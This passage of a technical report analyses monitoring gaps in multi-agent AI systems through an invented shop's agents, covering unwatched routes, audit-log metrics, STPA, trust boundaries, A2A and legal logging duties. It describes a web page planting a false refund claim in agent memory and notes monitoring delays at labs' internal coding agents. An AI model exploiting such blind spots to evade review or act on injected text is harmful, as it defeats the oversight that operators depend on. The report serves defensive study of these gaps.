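The seven known gaps are not equally urgent. One way to rank them is to delete every monitored arrow from the map and ask which sensitive components each agent can still reach. Whatever remains is a route that nobody watches at any point. In the example, the routes are:

- O → payment → outside fraud service
- R → database
- R → M → database
- R → memory → F

Suppose the shop considers the payment server and the database sensitive. The orchestrator can still reach the payment server through unmonitored arrows, and the research and mail agents can still reach the database the same way. The refund agent can reach neither unseen, because both of its outgoing arrows are monitored.

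The research agent (R) can reach the database directly or through the mail agent (M), which a list of separate gaps would not show. If the shop monitored only R → database, R could still ask M to look something up. Each of O → payment, R → database and M → database is an unmonitored route by itself, so the shop has to deal with all three.

It can do this with two recording points, at the entrances to the payment server and the database. Every request to either one passes through these points, whichever team owns the agent that sends it. If the people who already review the refund agent's traffic also review these records, three gaps close and coverage rises to 10 of 14, or 71%. Recording at the entrance also catches callers that aren't on any map, as long as each agent has its own login, so it can help identify some of the interfaces whose number was only estimated earlier.

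But deleting the monitored arrows can hide gaps, because a reviewer won't always notice when something harmful passes along them. Suppose the research agent reads a web page that falsely claims the shop pays double refunds on kettles, and stores the claim in memory. The refund agent then reads the claim and pays double. The payment is monitored, but the reviewer sees a refund in the usual format from the agent that normally pays refunds.

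The shop therefore needs a second search that keeps the monitored arrows. It looks for routes from an untrusted source to a sensitive action that include at least one unmonitored arrow. Tracing the returned web text this way finds web → R → memory → F → payment and web → R → M → email. Through the second route, a web page could influence what the shop writes to customers. The resulting list might look like this.

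| Rank | Gap | Reason | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O → payment | Unwatched route to money | Remove the permission, or record at the payment server |
| 2 | R → database | Unwatched and in use, by an agent that reads the web | Record at the database |
| 3 | M → database | Second route from R to customer records | Covered by the same recording |
| 4 | R → memory, memory → F | Web text can influence refunds | Record each write and who made it |
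| 5 | R → M | Web text can influence outgoing mail | Record the messages |
| 6 | Payment → fraud service | Customer data may leave, and the shop can't record it | Ask the payment company |

Someone could reasonably swap the first two gaps, because R → database carries traffic every day and nobody has ever seen O → payment in use. O → payment ranks first here because a payment is harder to reverse than a query and removing an unused permission may take only a few minutes.

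### Why the coverage percentage can mislead

If the shop removes the O → payment permission and records at the database, it monitors 9 of its 13 interfaces, or 69%. If it keeps the permission and monitors it, coverage is 71%. Removing the permission is safer but gives a lower score, so a team with a coverage target has a small incentive to keep a connection it doesn't need.

The percentage also depends on which interfaces are counted. *Governed MCP* replaced its claim of full coverage with a recount, in which 16 of 59 paths had no check. The author thinks ten of those paths need none, but the other six still lack one. Leaving out the ten would raise coverage from 43 of 59 (73%) to 43 of 49 (88%), with the same six gaps. The number of gaps is probably the most useful figure for someone who has to fix the system. These figures cover guards, not monitoring, and the author counted the paths in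 his own system, so an outside recount would be useful.

### Whether the records are good enough

An interface can count as monitored even if its records contain too little detail to judge what happened. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for this. They start from the actions in a run that are relevant to some rule, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and handovers between agents.

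*Action coverage rate* is the share of those actions that appear in the record at all:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{\text{relevant actions with any record}}{\text{all relevant actions}}.$$

Suppose the invented shop's agents perform 50 relevant actions one morning, and the only unrecorded ones are four database queries by the research agent. The action coverage rate is 46/50, or 92%, even though only half of the interfaces are monitored, because the monitored ones are the busiest. The rate would fall if the research agent queried the database more often, but O → payment has no effect on it because that interface wasn't used. The shop needs a second source, such as the database's own log, to know that the four queries happened.

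*Record fidelity* is the share of necessary fields that a record contains, averaged over only the actions that were recorded. If an investigator needs the caller, order number, amount and approval for each refund, and the log keeps only the caller and amount, record fidelity is 50%. A log with perfect action coverage can still have record fidelity near zero.

*Lifecycle phase coverage* is the share of a run's phases that appear in the record. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries customer records and tries to send an email. A policy check blocks the email, the agent rewrites it, a human approves the new version and the agent sends it. If the record contains only the query and the final email, it covers two of five phases, and a reader can't tell that the agent had to try twice. The researchers acknowledge that unless the system marks when each phase begins and ends,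 a missing approval could mean either that nobody approved the email or that nobody recorded the approval.

*Attribution completeness* is the share of relevant actions for which the record lists every responsible party, from the component that acted back to the person or program that started the task. If a refund's log entry includes the refund agent but not the orchestrator that assigned the task, the refund counts as zero. The rule is strict because a reviewer who knows only the last agent in the chain may well correct the wrong one.

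Nian and colleagues also prove a short proposition about missing fields. Let *π* be a rule that a program can check, and let *F*<sub>π</sub> be the fields needed to check it. If some field in *F*<sub>π</sub> is absent from the records of every step that could provide it, then

$$\pi = \bot,$$

which means that nobody can determine from the record whether the system followed the rule. Suppose the shop requires an employee to approve refunds above $100. If its log has no field for approvals, a million logged refunds can't show whether employees approved them.

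The researchers say that this is not a deep result, and it depends on the field being necessary for any verdict. If the rule also prohibited refunds above $500, a log without an approval field could still prove that a $600 refund violated it. Still, the proposition suggests a quick check before the system runs, in which a team compares the fields each rule needs with the format of the log. In the example, F → payment counts as monitored, but it would fail this check if the log had no approval field. The shop should then fix that problem before the less urgent gaps.

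The evidence for the measures is indirect. Nian and colleagues report 617 security findings in six well-known open-source agent projects, 64% of them in a category for tool functions that accept unchecked input from a model. These findings are security faults rather than missing records, but the researchers treat them as a sign that good records are unlikely. Raw counts also need checking, because when the researchers scanned another product, OpenClaw, with a later version of the same scanner, an automatic filter classified 615 of the 680 findings as likely false positives.

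Aegis, a program that checks and records tool calls before they run, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, so delay is a weak reason to leave a tool call unrecorded. Aegis might score badly on attribution completeness because it records which agent made the call but not the full chain of agents behind it.

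The third experiment tests what an investigator can recover when the logs are missing. The researchers hid statistical signals in each agent's text, then used them to identify which agent wrote each part of the final output. With all agent names removed, the method attributed 21.5% to 24.5% of the output to the correct agent, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives. This is some help to an investigator who has only the final text, but it doesn't show which agents communicated with each other, so it could not have revealed R → M.

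All three tools are the researchers' own, and the researchers haven't yet applied the full set of measures to a single deployed system. As a result, no one has published a normal value for action coverage rate or attribution completeness, and the researchers don't say what value is good enough.

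## What does architecture analysis find that a list of connections does not?

In Reid and colleagues' example of the retro games consoles, the fault was a missing connection between two agents, so neither a perfect list of the system's connections nor a comparison of maps would reveal it. To find such a fault, someone has to decide what the system must prevent, then work out which component or person needs which information to prevent it.

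### From losses to missing feedback

Safety engineers have a method for this called *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). Nancy Leveson began developing it in 2004 for complex systems, where accidents can happen even when no part has broken. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) is the manual for using it on real projects. The method has four steps.

The analyst first names the *losses*, outcomes that the people affected consider unacceptable, and the *hazards*, states of the system that can lead to a loss. According to VTT, a Finnish research organisation, a hazard is something designers can eliminate or control. An open refund order for a complaint the shop has already settled is therefore a hazard, but a customer's dishonesty is not.

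Next, the analyst draws who controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. The drawing includes people, such as the employee who approves refunds and whoever can switch the agents off. Each controller has a *process model*, its current picture of whatever it controls. For an agent, this is mostly the text in its prompt. *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a general loop in which an agent builds its prompt from stored state, acts, and updates the state with the result. If the result leaves out a fact, that fact can stay missing from every later step.

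In the third step, the analyst lists the commands that would be unsafe in some situation. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives four ways a command can go wrong. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it isn't needed, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for the wrong length of time. Slides by Thomas (2023), the handbook's co-author, use a fixed form for each entry, such as "Computer provides Shift-to-Park cmd while vehicle is moving". The form includes the situation because the same command is harmless when the vehicle is stopped.

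Finally, the analyst asks why a controller would give such a command. Often the controller has a false belief about the system because feedback was wrong, late or absent. Thomas (2020) gives the example of an aircraft accident, which he says he simplified. The pilot raised the nose at low airspeed, believing that thrust was increasing or soon would be, and the aircraft hit a sea wall. The command made sense given that belief, so the analyst looks for what should have corrected the belief.

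### An orchestrator that receives only a summary

Suppose the shop's payments server issues the refund for the broken kettle, but its response arrives after the refund agent has stopped waiting. The refund agent sends the orchestrator a summary, "Refund failed, no response", and the orchestrator orders the refund again, so the customer gets her money back twice.

Every arrow involved is on the map, and the shop's staff review the traffic between the orchestrator and the refund agent in both directions. They would see a failed refund followed by a sensible second attempt. STPA approaches the problem from the orchestrator's commands:

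| How the command goes wrong | Unsafe command | What the orchestrator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | It orders no refund, although the shop owes one | Whether the claim is valid |
| Given when not needed | It orders a refund that the server has already paid | The payment's status at the server |
| Wrong time | It orders a letter confirming payment before the money has left | When the payment went through |
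| Wrong duration | It stops the refund agent in the middle of a payment | Whether a call is still open |

For a command *c*, let *N*<sub>c</sub> be the facts the controller needs and *R*<sub>c</sub> the facts it receives. The missing feedback is

$$N_c \setminus R_c.$$

For the repeated refund, *N*<sub>c</sub> includes the payment's status at the server, but *R*<sub>c</sub> contains only the refund agent's conclusion about it. Summaries omit information by design, and Reid and colleagues count information loss among the main ways communication between agents fails.

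The shop could make the refund agent pass on the server's status and payment reference unchanged, and have it check the status again after a timeout. This would add information to an existing connection. The shop could also let the orchestrator query the payments server, but that would add another interface to monitor. Or the server could reject a second payment for the same order, so that the orchestrator's mistake would lose no money. Sending the orchestrator everything would defeat the purpose of a summary, which is to keep its prompt short.

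The same analysis applies to the people in charge. Someone at the shop can suspend all refunds. If she learns about double payments only from the monthly accounts, she may suspend refunds weeks late. Having an analyst read the refund log every Friday doesn't prevent this delay if the analyst doesn't know whom to tell.

### What STPA has found in AI systems

The most relevant application concerns a coding agent inside a company that builds frontier models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a generic company based on public documents and analyses it with STPA and two related methods. The STPA diagram has the company's code at the bottom and three controllers above it: the safety and security staff, the software engineer and the agent.

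An order to shut down an agent is an unsafe command if it arrives after the agent has done harm. The order may be late because a warning sat in a queue, or because staff recognised the danger but lost time getting a decision. The published material includes a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, in which an agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds would make 180 calls. Carlucci and colleagues also note that Anthropic and OpenAI have said their monitoring of internal agents happens after a session ends. A map of connections would count that interface as monitored, even though the monitor's risk score may reach the code reviewer after the code has been merged.

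A second method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), looks for gaps in documents that describe how a system should work. It produced about 50 items. Four kinds of control had no named person or team behind them:

- maintaining access policies
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them quarterly
- pausing, restricting or rerouting agents
- reporting incidents

The documents also gave someone the authority to widen deployment, but nobody the authority to narrow it. The researchers acknowledge that companies may well have such people without disclosing them, so the finding covers only the public record. A company could quickly check its own case by writing a name next to each item.

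The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to create a hazard. It pointed to a possible problem similar to the one with the orchestrator's summary. The code reviewer receives both the agent's code and the agent's explanation of it, and may check the code against that explanation instead of judging it independently. The researchers inferred this from how the work fits together and didn't observe any reviewers.

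In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted the steps of STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send email. They asked what each person involved values, turned those values into possible losses, and derived two requirements. Emails must not reveal private details, and the agent must promptly notify everyone attending after every change. The second requirement concerns feedback to the people affected. A list of connections can't express it, because the list includes the connection to the email service whether or not the agent uses it.

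They then wrote the requirements as formal rules and had a program search every possible run up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the program quickly found private data leaving by email, and with them it found no violation. The modelled system was small, and in a real system the rules would depend on private data being labelled correctly.

Both applications concern a single agent, and Barrett and colleagues explicitly exclude interactions between agents from their analysis. The evidence for using STPA on an orchestrator and its sub-agents is therefore indirect. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) concluded from three case studies that the method applies readily to AI systems in general. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool for safety analysis, where the controllers include the language model, the program that validates its output and the on-call engineer. An organization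 that uses an agent to monitor other agents should similarly include the monitor in the diagram, along with whoever is told when it stops working.

### Data-flow diagrams and trust boundaries

A *data-flow diagram* shows outside parties, programs and data stores, with arrows for the data that moves between them. The analyst draws *trust boundaries* across some of the arrows. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) places a boundary wherever data, instructions or requests pass between components with different privileges or assumptions about trust. At each boundary, the receiving component must check for itself who is asking, what that party may do, and whether the original source is still identifiable.

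The refund agent can pay out money and the letter agent can't, so their privileges differ and the notes file lies on a boundary between them. If the shop drew a single boundary around its three agents because it runs them all, the file would be inside and nobody would ask about it. The code that gives notes to the letter agent should check who wrote each one, whether that writer may influence letters, and whether the text originally came from a customer.

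The choice of boundaries determines which questions an analyst asks. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists seven kinds of boundary, with separate entries for agent to agent and for memory to session. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) defines five boundaries around an agent that researches questions on the web. One of them covers the loop from reading to planning, delegation among sub-agents, and their shared memory. Grouping these makes the diagram simpler, but an analyst might check the delegation and forget the memory.

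Traditional diagrams keep data and commands apart. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) argues that this is impossible for agents, because instructions are a form of data and data often contains instructions. The same problem affects STPA diagrams, where the refund agent's summary counts as feedback and is drawn as an upward arrow. The orchestrator receives the summary as text and may follow an instruction in it, so an upward arrow can also carry commands.

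The *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), from the software security non-profit OWASP, applies an existing list of threats to systems in which several agents coordinate. It uses MAESTRO, a layered framework that Huang's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025) introduced two months earlier. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, part of a third-party playbook for the guide, tells analysts to list every component and assign it to a layer, such as models, data, agent frameworks, infrastructure, or evaluation and observability. The playbook's *Overview* says the method should uncover threats that cross layers.

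Architecture analysis can find links between agents that don't go through their messages. The refund and letter agents both run in the framework layer, but they are connected by a notes file in the data layer, so a review of the framework layer alone would miss the link. Because logging belongs to the observability layer, an analyst can also look for links that have no arrow into it.

The guide seems weaker on delegation. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, found that the guide's gaps include unsafe delegation and reasoning that breaks down between a planning agent and the agents carrying out its plan. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* notes that a sub-agent may have different tools and memory from its caller, so handing over a task can widen authority unless explicit rules prevent it. Writing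 both agents' privileges next to each delegation arrow would show such cases.

The playbook's *Case Studies* describes the guide's three examples as plausible scenarios, not actual incidents. One of them has only one agent. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) claims that threat models don't yet reflect the shift to trust between models. That is overstated, since OWASP's guide was already more than a year old, but the criticism is fair for delegation.

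### The design structure matrix

A *design structure matrix* is a table with the same components along both sides and a mark wherever one depends on another. Unlike a diagram, it shows missing connections as empty cells, so people can ask about each one. Engineers can also compare the matrix with a table of which teams talk to each other.

Four components from the refund example show how it works. A 1 means the component in the row can pass something directly to the component in the column.

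| From / to | O | F | N | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator (O) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Refund agent (F) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Notes file (N) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Letter agent (L) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cell from F to L contains 0, because the refund agent never contacts the letter agent directly. Multiplying the matrix *A* by itself counts the routes with two steps:

$$A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1&0\\0&1&0&2\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

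The cell from F to L now contains 2. One route runs through the orchestrator and the other through the notes file:

$$(A^2)_{FL}=A_{FO}A_{OL}+A_{FN}A_{NL}=1+1=2.$$

On a well-connected system, this soon stops being informative. Within three steps, each of these four components can reach every other. It's better to keep only the unmonitored arrows before squaring. The shop's staff already review the orchestrator's traffic, which leaves F → N and N → L. If *U* is the matrix of those two arrows, then

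$$U^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The only remaining entry is the route from the refund agent to the letter agent through shared memory. A program that searches the graph would find the same route and would be more practical for a system with hundreds of components.

The matrix can also be used to check quickly for missing feedback. If the cell for a command contains 1 and its mirror image across the diagonal contains 0, the recipient sends nothing directly back. Both of the orchestrator's assignments pass this check, even though one of the replies is the misleading summary, because a 1 shows only that a reply is possible. Someone still has to read the reply to see whether it's adequate.

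### How many hazards the methods find

No published study seems to have compared STPA, data-flow diagrams and design structure matrices on the same system. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) comes closest. It reports an experiment with 21 students that compared STPA with two older methods, fault tree analysis (FTA) and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). FTA traces an accident back to combinations of causes, and FMEA examines how each component could fail.

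The students worked in three groups of seven on software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings. Every group used each method once, on a different system each time, with two hours per task. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted the safety requirements the groups wrote down.

| Method | Share of requirements found | Share of types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
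| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| FTA | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The differences in effectiveness were statistically significant, but the first column, labelled recall, may not show how much each method missed. Nobody had a complete list of requirements, so the researchers divided by the combined total from all three methods. The three shares add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that the researchers counted a requirement separately each time a group reported it. If so, the column measures how much each method produced. STPA produced 36% more requirements than FMEA in 23% more time, so part of its lead may come from the extra time.

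The share of types is more relevant to finding missing feedback, which was one of the types. But the categories came partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which may have favoured her method. Each method's result also comes from only three group reports by people with little experience of safety analysis.

A trial at the Japanese space agency JAXA had a similar result. According to slides by Kim, STPA found everything that a fault tree analysis of an unmanned spacecraft had found, plus further scenarios involving design flaws, software errors and interactions. The slides give no counts. Neither comparison involved AI agents, so the results support trying STPA but don't show how many missing interfaces it would find.

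### Diagrams of the system as it runs

The main objection to these methods is that analysts draw the system as its designers imagined it. Carlucci and colleagues concede this about their own work, since FRAM requires watching people work and they had only documents. They also expect that different analysts would draw different control structures from the same sources. Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* says that a threat model in a document is out of date as soon as someone writes it. An analyst who drew OpenAI's package store only as a source of packages would have analyzed an outdated version of the system, however careful their questions.

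One reply is to start from a map recovered from code or from the running system. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a tool that does threat modelling on codebases and can run as part of the software build. This answers the objection fairly well for data-flow diagrams and matrices, which mostly need correct components and arrows. In OpenAI's case, squaring the matrix of a map that included permissions would have shown the two-step routes between agents through the store.

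It answers the objection less well for STPA. A recovered map doesn't show which arrows are commands, or whether the refund agent's summary to the orchestrator includes the payment's status. If the shop has chosen to record content in its traces, an analyst can check the second point by comparing the server's responses with the summaries for a few dozen refunds.

Traces can't show where feedback between people is missing. At OpenAI, they would not have shown that the leaders handling the July outage hadn't heard about the agents' message board. An analyst who drew those leaders as a controller might have asked what they needed to know before agents could use the new store, although that is easier to say in hindsight.

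Even an up-to-date map of connections can be falsely reassuring. Carlucci and colleagues point out that when a company upgrades a model, the agent's behaviour changes suddenly while its monitoring remains calibrated to the old model. If the connections stay the same, a team that repeats the analysis only when the map changes would not repeat it after the upgrade.

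## What can be mapped when part of the system belongs to another company?

A company can map its own agents from code and from traces, but both maps usually stop where another company's systems begin. Suppose the courier that delivered the broken kettle is liable for the damage and handles claims with its own agent. The shop's orchestrator sends a claim to that agent, which checks photographs from the depot and then calls a tool that belongs to the courier's insurer. The shop already depends on two other companies, one that hosts its language model and one that runs its payments server.

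### Who holds which records

| Company | What it can record | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Every prompt, tool call and claim it sends, and every reply | What the model host keeps; the payments server's request to the card processor; anything behind the courier's agent |
| Model host | Prompts and outputs under the shop's account | Whether the shop's code acted on an output, unless a later prompt includes the result |
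| Payments company | The call, its arguments and the request to the card processor | The complaint, and usually who at the shop started the task |
| Courier | The claim, its own agent's steps and the call to the insurer | Whether the shop has already refunded the customer |

Agents put the results of tool calls into their next prompt, so the model host receives text from interfaces it has no part in and may hold more information than its place on the map suggests. If the courier uses the same host, it receives text from both sides of the claim, though it may have no right to combine the two sets of text.

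*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) examines systems in which one company's agent delegates to another's, which may call a third company's tool. Each company can use its own log to stop its own agent, but the logs may disagree. If a shop's log shows a claim for $40 and the courier's log shows $400, neither company can tell from its own log which amount the shop claimed. The paper proposes a verifier, accepted by both companies, that compares identifiers, times, the order of events and the stated outcome. The verifier needs a record of who authorised each handover and a link from each step to its cause, so the companies have to agree on those records before they have a dispute.

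Many companies would give such a verifier incomplete records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The paper infers that, if the survey is representative, about three quarters of deployments lack accountability. That overstates the gap, because an organisation that can't trace actions in one environment may be able to in the others.

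### What Agent2Agent leaves out

The shop might reach the courier's agent through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for passing tasks between agents. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. An agent that accepts A2A tasks publishes an *agent card*, a file that lists its capabilities. The card is at a fixed address on the company's website, so the shop can read it without asking for it. The Agentic AI Foundation says the file was renamed in July 2025, so a scanner written from an older guide may look for the old name.

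The card doesn't show how the agent works. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this "opaque execution", meaning that agents cooperate through declared capabilities and the information they exchange, without having to share their plans or how their tools work. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* presents this as protection for private data and intellectual property. The courier has a fair reason to want it, since a shop that knew the courier's rules for rejecting claims could write claims to avoid rejection.

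The shop can therefore map the courier's agent only as a single node, without showing its sub-agents or the insurer behind it. Version 1.0 added signed cards, but a signature proves only who issued the card, so the card may still omit some of what the agent does.

The safest assumption about an opaque node is that anything sent into it can come out on any arrow that leaves it. With *p* arrows in and *q* arrows out, the shop should assume *p* × *q* possible flows. If the refund agent sends claims to the courier's agent, the letter agent asks it about deliveries, and both get replies, there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible flows. One runs from the refund agent to the letter agent through the courier's agent. That flow can't occur if the courier's agent remembers nothing between tasks, but the shop would have to rely on the courier's assurance that this is so.

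A2A also allows companies to share more. Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends that both sides pass on trace identifiers, and an optional extension in Google's *A2A Extensions* can nest the second agent's trace inside the first agent's. Both agents must support the extension, so the courier decides whether the shop's trace continues past the boundary. A draft on the IETF site, where engineers propose internet standards, argues that businesses need agents' entire interaction history for audits, and that this need is a challenge for the protocol.

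### Monitoring at the edge

The shop can record everything it sends to the courier's system, and everything it receives back, without the courier's help. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the caller's identity, the task description, the authorisation token, the time and the outcome of every A2A exchange. Its sample record adds identifiers that link the exchange to the rest of the workflow, but has no field for the task description, so nobody could tell from the log whether a claim was for $40 or $400. The sample improves on the recommendation by storing the scope of the permission instead of the token, because anyone who stole the log could use any working tokens in it.

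Edge monitoring requires storage and a reviewer's time, and it doesn't show what caused the results it records. If the courier's agent starts rejecting every claim for kettles, the shop will notice the pattern but won't know whether the courier changed a rule, upgraded its model or switched insurers.

### The Gradient Institute's three tiers

The Australian government commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) as a follow-up to the Gradient Institute's 2025 report and published it on 10 August 2026. The new report sorts systems by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations follow common rules, which they negotiate or accept from a platform. *Open environments* have no central authority, and an agent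 may not know whom it is dealing with.

The shop's own agents belong in the singular tier even though another company hosts their model, because Reid and colleagues treat a company and its model vendor as jointly deploying one agent. This grouping makes sense for deciding who is in charge of the agent, but a map still needs the arrows to the host. The courier's agent puts the system in the federated tier if the two companies have agreed on rules, and in the open tier if they haven't. The customer can also change the tier if she has an agent write her complaint, because the shop is then dealing with an agent it doesn't govern and may not know about.

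Reid and colleagues list *cross-organisational opacity* among the risks of the federated tier. Each company keeps its own logs, identity system and monitoring, and by default these aren't connected to the other companies' systems. Reid and colleagues also expect companies to rely on the same commercial models without knowing it, so the shop's agent and the courier's could make the same mistake about a claim.

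They group their controls by who can act on them. These are the ones most relevant to mapping:

| Who can act | Controls |
|---|---|
| One company alone | Log the full chain of its agents' actions; give each agent an identity and a named owner; restrict agents to approved services |
| The companies, by agreement | Map the data that crosses between them; define shared terms; report incidents to each other; test their agents together |
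| Whoever runs the shared infrastructure | Provide common identities and a tamper-evident log; enforce message formats; monitor the whole population of agents |
| Nobody yet, in open environments | Issue identities that every agent must carry; halt a failure that spreads across platforms |

The joint map would help most, because each company can fill in a part that the others can't see. A similar exercise might have revealed that Anthropic and its evaluation partner disagreed about whether their tests had internet access. However, a joint map covers only data that is meant to cross between companies. Reid and colleagues also describe *substrate escape*, in which an outsider induces an agent to connect to a service that nobody planned for. To find such a connection, the companies would have to compare their joint map with records from the edge.

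Recording a mistake is also less useful when another company has already acted on it. In an invented example from the report, a buyer authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000. The buyer can't simply cancel and has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again just before committing would have prevented this.

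Reid and colleagues don't measure how well their controls work. In consultations with industry, they also found that organisations rarely connect agents by design. In several of their examples of cross-company trade, one side is still largely human. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports more activity, with businesses using the protocol in production. The two accounts are compatible, because supporting a protocol takes less commitment than using it for real work. The foundation also has an interest in promoting its own project.

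### What the other company can add

A contract can give the shop access to the courier's logs. It should specify how long the courier keeps them, because an agent's mistake can take months to come to light. It should also require the courier to tell the shop when the courier's agent starts sending data to a new company, since that changes the map. Getting these terms takes legal work and bargaining power, and a small shop may have little leverage with a large payments company.

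Sharing trace identifiers takes less work. The shop sends an identifier with the claim, and the courier stores it in its own log. Neither company has to show the other its log unless there is a problem, and investigators can then match the two logs by identifier instead of guessing from the times. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that guessing is unreliable because, even when ordinary logs record every action correctly, overlapping tasks and retries often make it impossible to tell which actions belonged to which delegation. The paper proposes keeping two linked graphs, one of who passed authority to whom and one of what ran.

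An identifier is weak evidence in a dispute, because anyone who has seen it can copy it. A digital signature is stronger, since only the holder of a secret key can produce it and anyone can check it. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) examines who should sign a record of delegation. If only the courier signs, someone who steals its key can invent a $4,000 claim from the shop, and the false record will pass the check. The paper's alternative accepts a delegation from *A* to *B* only if both signatures are valid:

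$$\text{valid}(A \to B) = V(\sigma_A) \land V(\sigma_B).$$

The forged claim now fails because the shop's signature is missing. The method offers no protection if an attacker tricks the shop's own agent into making the claim, because both signatures are then genuine. Reid and colleagues similarly note that a signed log proves only that the signer vouched for the record, not that the action happened. Both companies also have to protect their keys and run compatible software. According to the paper, simpler linked records are appropriate within a single organisation, so signatures from both sides are mainly worth the trouble for handovers between companies, especially those that move money.

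### Cost, confidentiality and personal data

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe a bank whose agents check new clients. Recording every model call, tool call and exchange between agents would be impractically expensive, and other companies would hold some of the data and not share it. They recommend monitoring in proportion to risk, so that an agent that summarises meetings gets less attention than one that checks loan applications. They point out that Anthropic reduced the computing overhead of one set of safety filters from 23% to about 1% by checking all traffic lightly and analysing only the suspicious part in depth.

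They also cite the cybersecurity practice of logging perhaps one network packet in 1,000. Sampling at that rate would leave rarely used connections off a map, so the shop should still count every exchange with an outside company.

The courier may object that its logs would reveal trade secrets. Reid and colleagues accept that counterparties need not be open to full inspection, and suggest shared monitoring of the whole system instead. For its map, the shop mainly needs to know which companies receive its data and whether anybody reviews what the courier's agent does. The courier can answer both questions without disclosing any prompts. If it still wants to keep its insurer's name secret, the shop could record only "an insurer" and the country where that insurer operates.

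Sharing logs also puts customers' details in more places, and the company that shared them can't take them back. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents work with placeholders and that separate software insert the real values only for an authorised recipient. They mention a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format for agents' traces, with rules from the start on what companies log, who can read it and how long they keep it.

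These are good answers for routine monitoring, but they don't settle how long to keep the logs. Deleting them early protects customers, though it may also destroy the only evidence of what an agent did to one of them.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires logs only for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that refunds kettles would probably not be classed as high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers, who develop these systems, and deployers, who use them, to keep only the logs they control, for at least six months. These articles would therefore not require a deployer to obtain a supplier's logs, even for a high-risk system.

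These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Annex IV is the closest the Act comes to requiring a map. Providers of high-risk systems must document how the software components fit together and how the system interacts with outside software, including other AI systems. The annex doesn't require them to record which of those connections are monitored. Article 25 requires many suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give the provider. Such an agreement could support a request for logs.

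The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is more relevant to an ordinary shop. It requires firms, except some smaller ones, to record the categories of recipients of personal data. That record would include couriers, but not the particular agent that sends them the data.

Singapore and the Australian Signals Directorate, with partner agencies, also published official guidance on agents in 2026. Reid and colleagues cite the Singapore framework when they recommend mapping data flows between organisations and adding agents to a company's existing identity system. Giving every agent an identity and a named owner starts an inventory, but it lists only the agents, not their connections. AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, requires companies seeking certification to log the full chain of actions.

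EU financial firms have the clearest duty to map connections. Article 8 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires them to map the links and dependencies between their information and technology assets. They must also identify their connections to outside technology providers that support critical or important functions. The article doesn't mention AI agents, but an agent is software, so a bank would struggle to justify leaving out its agents' connections.

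## Does organisational structure predict neglected interfaces in conventional engineering?

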